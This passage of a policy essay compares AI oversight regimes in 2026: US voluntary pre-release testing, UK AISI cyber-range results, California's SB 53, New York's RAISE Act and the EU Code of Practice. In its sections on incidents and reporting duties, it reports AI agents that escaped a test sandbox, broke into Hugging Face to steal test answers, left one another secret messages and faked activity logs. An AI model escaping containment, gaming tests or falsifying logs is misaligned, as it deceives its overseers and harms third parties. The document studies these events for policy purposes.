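The order then calls for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies while it is still under development. If it does, the developer can give the government access. The government has to meet conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by its own staff. Government testing can start at most 30 days before trusted partners get access. If partners then had the model for a month before its public release, government testing could start two months before that release.

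Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it contains no criteria for who qualifies as a partner.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered this the order's main failing because it set up a system of oversight without requiring anyone to use it. The Congressional Research Service gives three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried about how officials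 could use the discretion the order gave them, since it seemed to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

### How voluntary access became pressure

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from the American public too. The controls lasted until 30 June.

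On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners and that OpenAI had acted under pressure. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

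The framework for such cases did not exist yet. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration had finished it by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives his argument in full. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But by the summer, officials were deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it was in a poor position to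 refuse a request.

Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well. The company wanted to release the model, waited because officials asked it to, and released it after they agreed. But the wait was short, and one case doesn't show that companies will always need permission. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

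His stronger complaint is that nobody could check the government's reasons. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without public rules, he argues, it could also favour its friends. It could, for example, secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

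The export controls in June were the year's most forceful government action on a model, but they aren't evidence that testing before release works. The warning behind them reportedly concerned jailbreaks of models that were already in use outside Anthropic. Supporters of government testing can still point out that officials acted quickly. However, the controls may make testing harder, because a company that could lose its product after a bad result has less reason to volunteer a model, although refusing might now seem just as risky.

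### Washington and the British testers

British testing turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to American organisations but made an exception for UK AISI. In September, it did not give the institute the successor model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

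The request makes sense if the aim is to repair American systems first, because each additional government with access could leak the model or a list of flaws. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so an American head start leaves them exposed for longer if the model leaks or a rival soon builds one as good. The United States also loses a second set of testers, and the GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows that those testers find serious flaws.

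The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that companies could again give models to UK AISI before release. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI, at least, resumed sharing, and by 10 November UK AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

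### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of that test on 1 December 2026, together with results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the test with an earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The range's designers had deliberately left a way in, so a model only had to find it and carry out the attack.

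The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The range had no planted way in, so a model had to find a route that these experts had missed.

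| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | From 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | Mid-November 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

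This doesn't mean anyone with $168 can break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limitations that UK AISI acknowledged. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, and the models had no internet access.

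The safeguards were also off. OpenAI reports that in its own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one in twelve requests still got through.

UK AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range every time, so the test does not show what harder networks it could have broken into. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, called Zero Energy, and expected it to last much longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. If new models keep arriving faster than new ranges, testers will often be able to say only that a model passed every test they had.

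The result did help to check OpenAI's claim that both Astra models have "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. UK AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition.

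The public got this confirmation late. When the report appeared, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks. The release of GPT-6 Astra had begun 89 days earlier, on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). UK AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks before its release, but published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The warning that the public received before release came from OpenAI, which announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra.

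UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch, so officials could have acted sooner than the public. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The test may have influenced those decisions, but OpenAI also had its own evidence that the model was dangerous. Supporters of early testing would want UK AISI to privately warn the people who run important British systems. It may have done so, but outsiders can't tell, and a few days would have left little time for repairs.

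### Who should judge, and should testing be compulsory?

UK AISI published enough about Zero Energy for other people to criticise it, but the NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't do the same. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch the mistake.

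This slightly overstates the director's power. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share the work of building the benchmark, and the director has to consult other officials. But they all belong to the same administration, so there is still no outside check.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres are independent organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and staff who understand both AI and computer security, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to publish criteria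 for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The ones Liu names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to embarrass the department. Even so, a system that included them would be better placed to find technical mistakes than one with no outside reviewers. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The added time matters more, because the order allows at most 30 days.

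Other proposals would make testing compulsory. OpenAI's framework would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. CAISI would also develop its methods together with the companies whose models it evaluated. The plan would at least give the government a legal right to see each model, whereas developers now provide access by agreement or under pressure.

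Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days later. It would model AI testing on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. This would address Transformer's complaint that companies can ignore the testers, but it would also create the choke point that the James Madison Institute feared. Conner would accept a power to restrict models temporarily if the government had to disclose its use, companies could challenge it in court and Congress could override it.

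Congress has several bills to consider. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Conner cites two more, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with restrictions on models.

A compulsory test would need a sound way of measuring danger, especially if failing it could keep a product off the market. Khan notes that two of the four risks in OpenAI's framework, AI escaping human control and AI speeding up its own development, have no accepted measure. Hacking is easier to test, but even the Zero Energy range contained a setup error. UK AISI could deal with the error by disclosing it and planning separate tests for attackers who start inside and outside the network. If the test had decided whether OpenAI could sell the model, OpenAI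 would have had good grounds for an appeal.

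## The case for reporting duties in law: California and New York

Government testing in the United States depends on companies volunteering their models, and officials may keep the results to themselves. A reporting law requires a company to disclose certain facts and lets the state penalize it for failing to report or reporting falsely. California has had such a law, SB 53, since 1 January 2026. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

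### Why make disclosure compulsory?

AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares this with what oil companies knew about climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in 2024, around the time he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know and outsiders get the means to check it.

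Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A reporting law can stop a company from dropping such a promise quietly, but it can't make the company keep the promise unless the promise is part of something the law enforces.

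A legal duty to publish safety procedures and follow them also lets officials compare what a company promised with what it did. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists three aims for reporting: to make people aware of risks, to push developers towards safer practices, and to give policymakers enough information to respond. For example, a developer that reads about another company's failure can check its own models for the same fault, and security officials who learn of a new hacking capability can ask for more tests.

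Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses as well as actual harm. Information about risks would go to governments, independent experts and other participating developers, while commercially sensitive details would go only to governments. To make good use of the reports, they say, a government body needs secure systems, technical expertise, independence, and the authority and resources to act. California's law meets only some of these conditions.

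### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

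California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't require a company to warn anyone if it expects its next model to eliminate thousands of jobs.

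| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of deployment | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence |
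| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | The state, in confidence |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Unredacted text of published documents | Any frontier developer that redacts | Kept for five years | Nobody, unless an investigator obtains it |

The safety framework describes how a large developer tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to deploy a model, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its own framework, but the law does not prescribe particular tests or safety levels. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification.

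Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Trusted-partner access therefore probably counts as deployment, and would trigger a public report even if the company never plans a public release. Use by only the developer's own staff does not trigger that report.

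For those models, the law relies on the internal-use summary. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable" schedule by telling OES in writing. OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

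Whistleblowers can also reveal information the company would rather keep private. A developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one.

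However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. One of them removed contractors, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

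Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but where possible they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales, so a single penalty is unlikely to deter it, though bad publicity and a long court case might.

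### What the annual reports can tell outsiders

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined across companies. The report could show whether incidents are becoming more common and perhaps what kinds occur, but it won't identify the company or model involved. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

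This report doesn't cover internal-use summaries. The attorney general will produce a similar report on whistleblowers, but the law provides no public account, even an anonymous one, of what companies tell the state about the risks of their internal models. If every large developer reported that its newest internal model was much riskier than anything on sale, California residents would not learn this from either report.

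### The incident that California did not have to hear about

The limits of the incident duty became clear in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off their cyber safeguards and confined them to a system without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

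Jonathan Snow, an OES official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a company loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

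KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought that the hack arguably met this part of the definition. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

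More evidence of deception emerged in late August, after Snow's testimony. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident and found that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring.

The remaining requirement is to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Snow may have been right about the law. But the state needs information to judge whether an incident shows a greater risk, and Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce that information instead of requiring a report only once the risk has been established.

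An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to exclude minor breaches, but not to exclude an attack on another company by AI agents that had escaped their test environment. The gap resulted partly from a deliberate compromise. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns, including by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

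The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A compulsory report under SB 53 might have told outsiders even less, since the law requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

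### Compliance and enforcement so far

At the August hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company's website has a framework and transparency report. Compliance with the confidential duties is harder to judge because outsiders can't read the internal-use summaries or check whether each developer has sent one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the AI policy group ARI, had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions because there was no systematic way to verify compliance.

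The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act on the Hugging Face hack, announcing an investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds that his department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta blames the attack on the lack of safeguards.

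The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and doesn't depend on a duty to report. California has shown that it can respond forcefully to a danger from internal models, but it learned of this one from public announcements that SB 53 did not require.

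OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026 asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity rules and a requirement that developers monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection would matter more if California extended the law to start-ups, since most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

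### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face might escape the reporting duty in New York and Illinois too.

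New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The shorter deadline won't help with incidents that developers aren't required to report. The new office could make more difference if New York hires people who can understand the reports and ask useful questions about them.

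Federal law could override these state laws. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and OES may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, and as of September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. ARI quoted Newsom's verdict that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and opposed using it as the national standard.

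### What must an internal-use summary contain?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it doesn't specify what an internal-use summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to name its unreleased models, describe their capabilities or explain what staff use them for. The state's instructions, in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeat the law's wording without listing any required contents.

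The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does no assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less thoroughly. The safety framework partly addresses this problem, because it must describe how the company assesses the risks of internal use. A company that promises regular assessments but doesn't carry them out breaks the law, but each company writes its own promise and can make it vague.

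Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, points out in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that companies have to file summaries even when nothing has changed. It warns that these could bury important information in routine paperwork unless OES analyses and shares what it receives.

OES has limited scope to share internal-use summaries. The law expressly allows it to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the Legislature, federal officials and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the summaries may contain some of the best evidence about threats to national security, which the federal government is better equipped to handle. OES could receive a warning about a dangerous model without the power to restrict it or clear permission to tell the NSA.

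An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some information should go only to selected recipients, but they would often prioritize public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. Secrecy makes sense for instructions on exploiting a model's weaknesses, but it is harder to justify for the fact that a company is using a model much more capable than its public ones.

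Defenders reply that fixed rules could quickly become outdated. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to more detailed rules. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence about it. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to get better incident reports and strengthen independent assessment. Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 to be updated.

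This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests, which may stop working as models improve, but a weaker one for leaving out basic facts, such as which unreleased models a company uses and for what. Several researchers have proposed minimum contents for such reports. The law's update process won't add them, because the Department of Technology's annual recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, concern which models and developers the law should cover.

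California may soon go further. *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) describes a bill backed by Bonta to slow AI development and manage its risks. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. With enough access, an auditor inside a company could compare an internal-use summary with the model it describes, whereas OES now has to judge the summary largely from what the company chose to include.

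## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Under the AI Act, a binding law, EU officials can demand documents and test a model themselves, while California's officials rely largely on companies' own summaries. A voluntary Code of Practice details how companies can comply with the Act. Unlike SB 53, the Code also asks companies to forecast when their models will become more dangerous.

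### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to "providers", the companies that develop them, when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU threshold, so today's frontier models are probably far above it. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

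The Act leaves open how thoroughly a company must do these things. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must write its own definition of acceptable risk in advance and may only go ahead with a model that stays within it.

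Companies have a practical reason to sign. CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Code states, however, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. CSET reported in July 2025 that Google and the French company Mistral AI had voiced support, while Meta had said it would not sign. Meta's models are still subject to the law, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can't hold Meta to the Code's list of contents and deadlines.

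The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which new models had to comply with these duties, and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers practical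 matters such as how a provider must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help test it.

Before August, the EU depended on developers to offer access to their models. Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size will struggle to test every frontier model closely, so it will need reports to help it choose which ones to test.

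A Scientific Panel of independent experts can also warn the AI Office of a danger. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert by simple majority, after which the Commission can request information, evaluate a model or designate it as posing systemic risk. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI.

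The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reported about 30 recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

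That question had become urgent over the summer, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so enforcement had not gone further after four months.

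In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a tougher line, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond that it had fixed the problem or switched models. A recall would also do little about a model that only the company's staff had used.

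The Code's duty to report incidents is broad, but its value depends on companies complying, and the record so far is mixed. Measure 9.3 gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California's officials said OpenAI did not have to report to them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier story that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on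 an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

### What the AI Office can learn in advance

The earliest notice of a new model comes from the Act itself. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets ahead, so the Commission could receive this notice while the model is still in training. But officials would mainly learn that a large model is coming. GPT-4 was above the threshold when OpenAI released it in 2023, so crossing it is weak evidence of how dangerous a new model will be.

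Measure 1.1 of the Code comes closer to requiring a forecast of danger. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that divides each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain its assumptions.

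The wording is useful because the estimate is of when the company will have such a model, which may be well before it sells one. Suppose a company's next cyber tier is a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, and the company estimates a 50% chance of having one within nine months. Officials could use those months to get hospitals and banks to fix their software. By contrast, British testers learned only days before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra that it could solve their hardest network.

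A company can also meet this requirement without telling officials much. It could give a five-year range, or define its next tier so that only an extreme capability would count. It has to reassess the Framework only once a year, unless it has reason to think the document no longer works. The Code treats statements about future plans as subject to change, which is reasonable, but a company can therefore be badly wrong without breaking a commitment.

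The other warnings come in the Model Report, the safety and security report that a signatory gives the AI Office for each model. Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A good description would show officials whether the model occasionally helps researchers write code or runs most of their experiments. The company must also list the versions on sale or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ, which could reveal that staff use a stronger model than customers get.

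Measure 7.3 also requires an outlook for the next six months. The company must outline the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, the company may already be using a successor when it writes this outlook. The Code requires only a "high-level description", though, so officials may have to press for specifics.

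Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that could change the risks from AI more broadly, such as a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient model design, or methods that make it easier to train a model across many sites. The company should also tell the AI Office if people can no longer easily read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because many safety checks depend on reading that text.

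The company's account would be hard to trust without outside evidence. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify this. Measure 7.3 also requires all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can request more samples. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, they can look at several attempts and judge whether the model was incapable or the test was badly designed.

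Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access could help outsiders find flaws that the company missed, but it isn't required before the model is on the market.

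SB 53 does not require a forecast of the next risk tier, a six-month outlook, an account of how a model helps build other models, or samples from tests. It requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to hand over the evaluators' reports.

### When the reports arrive

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
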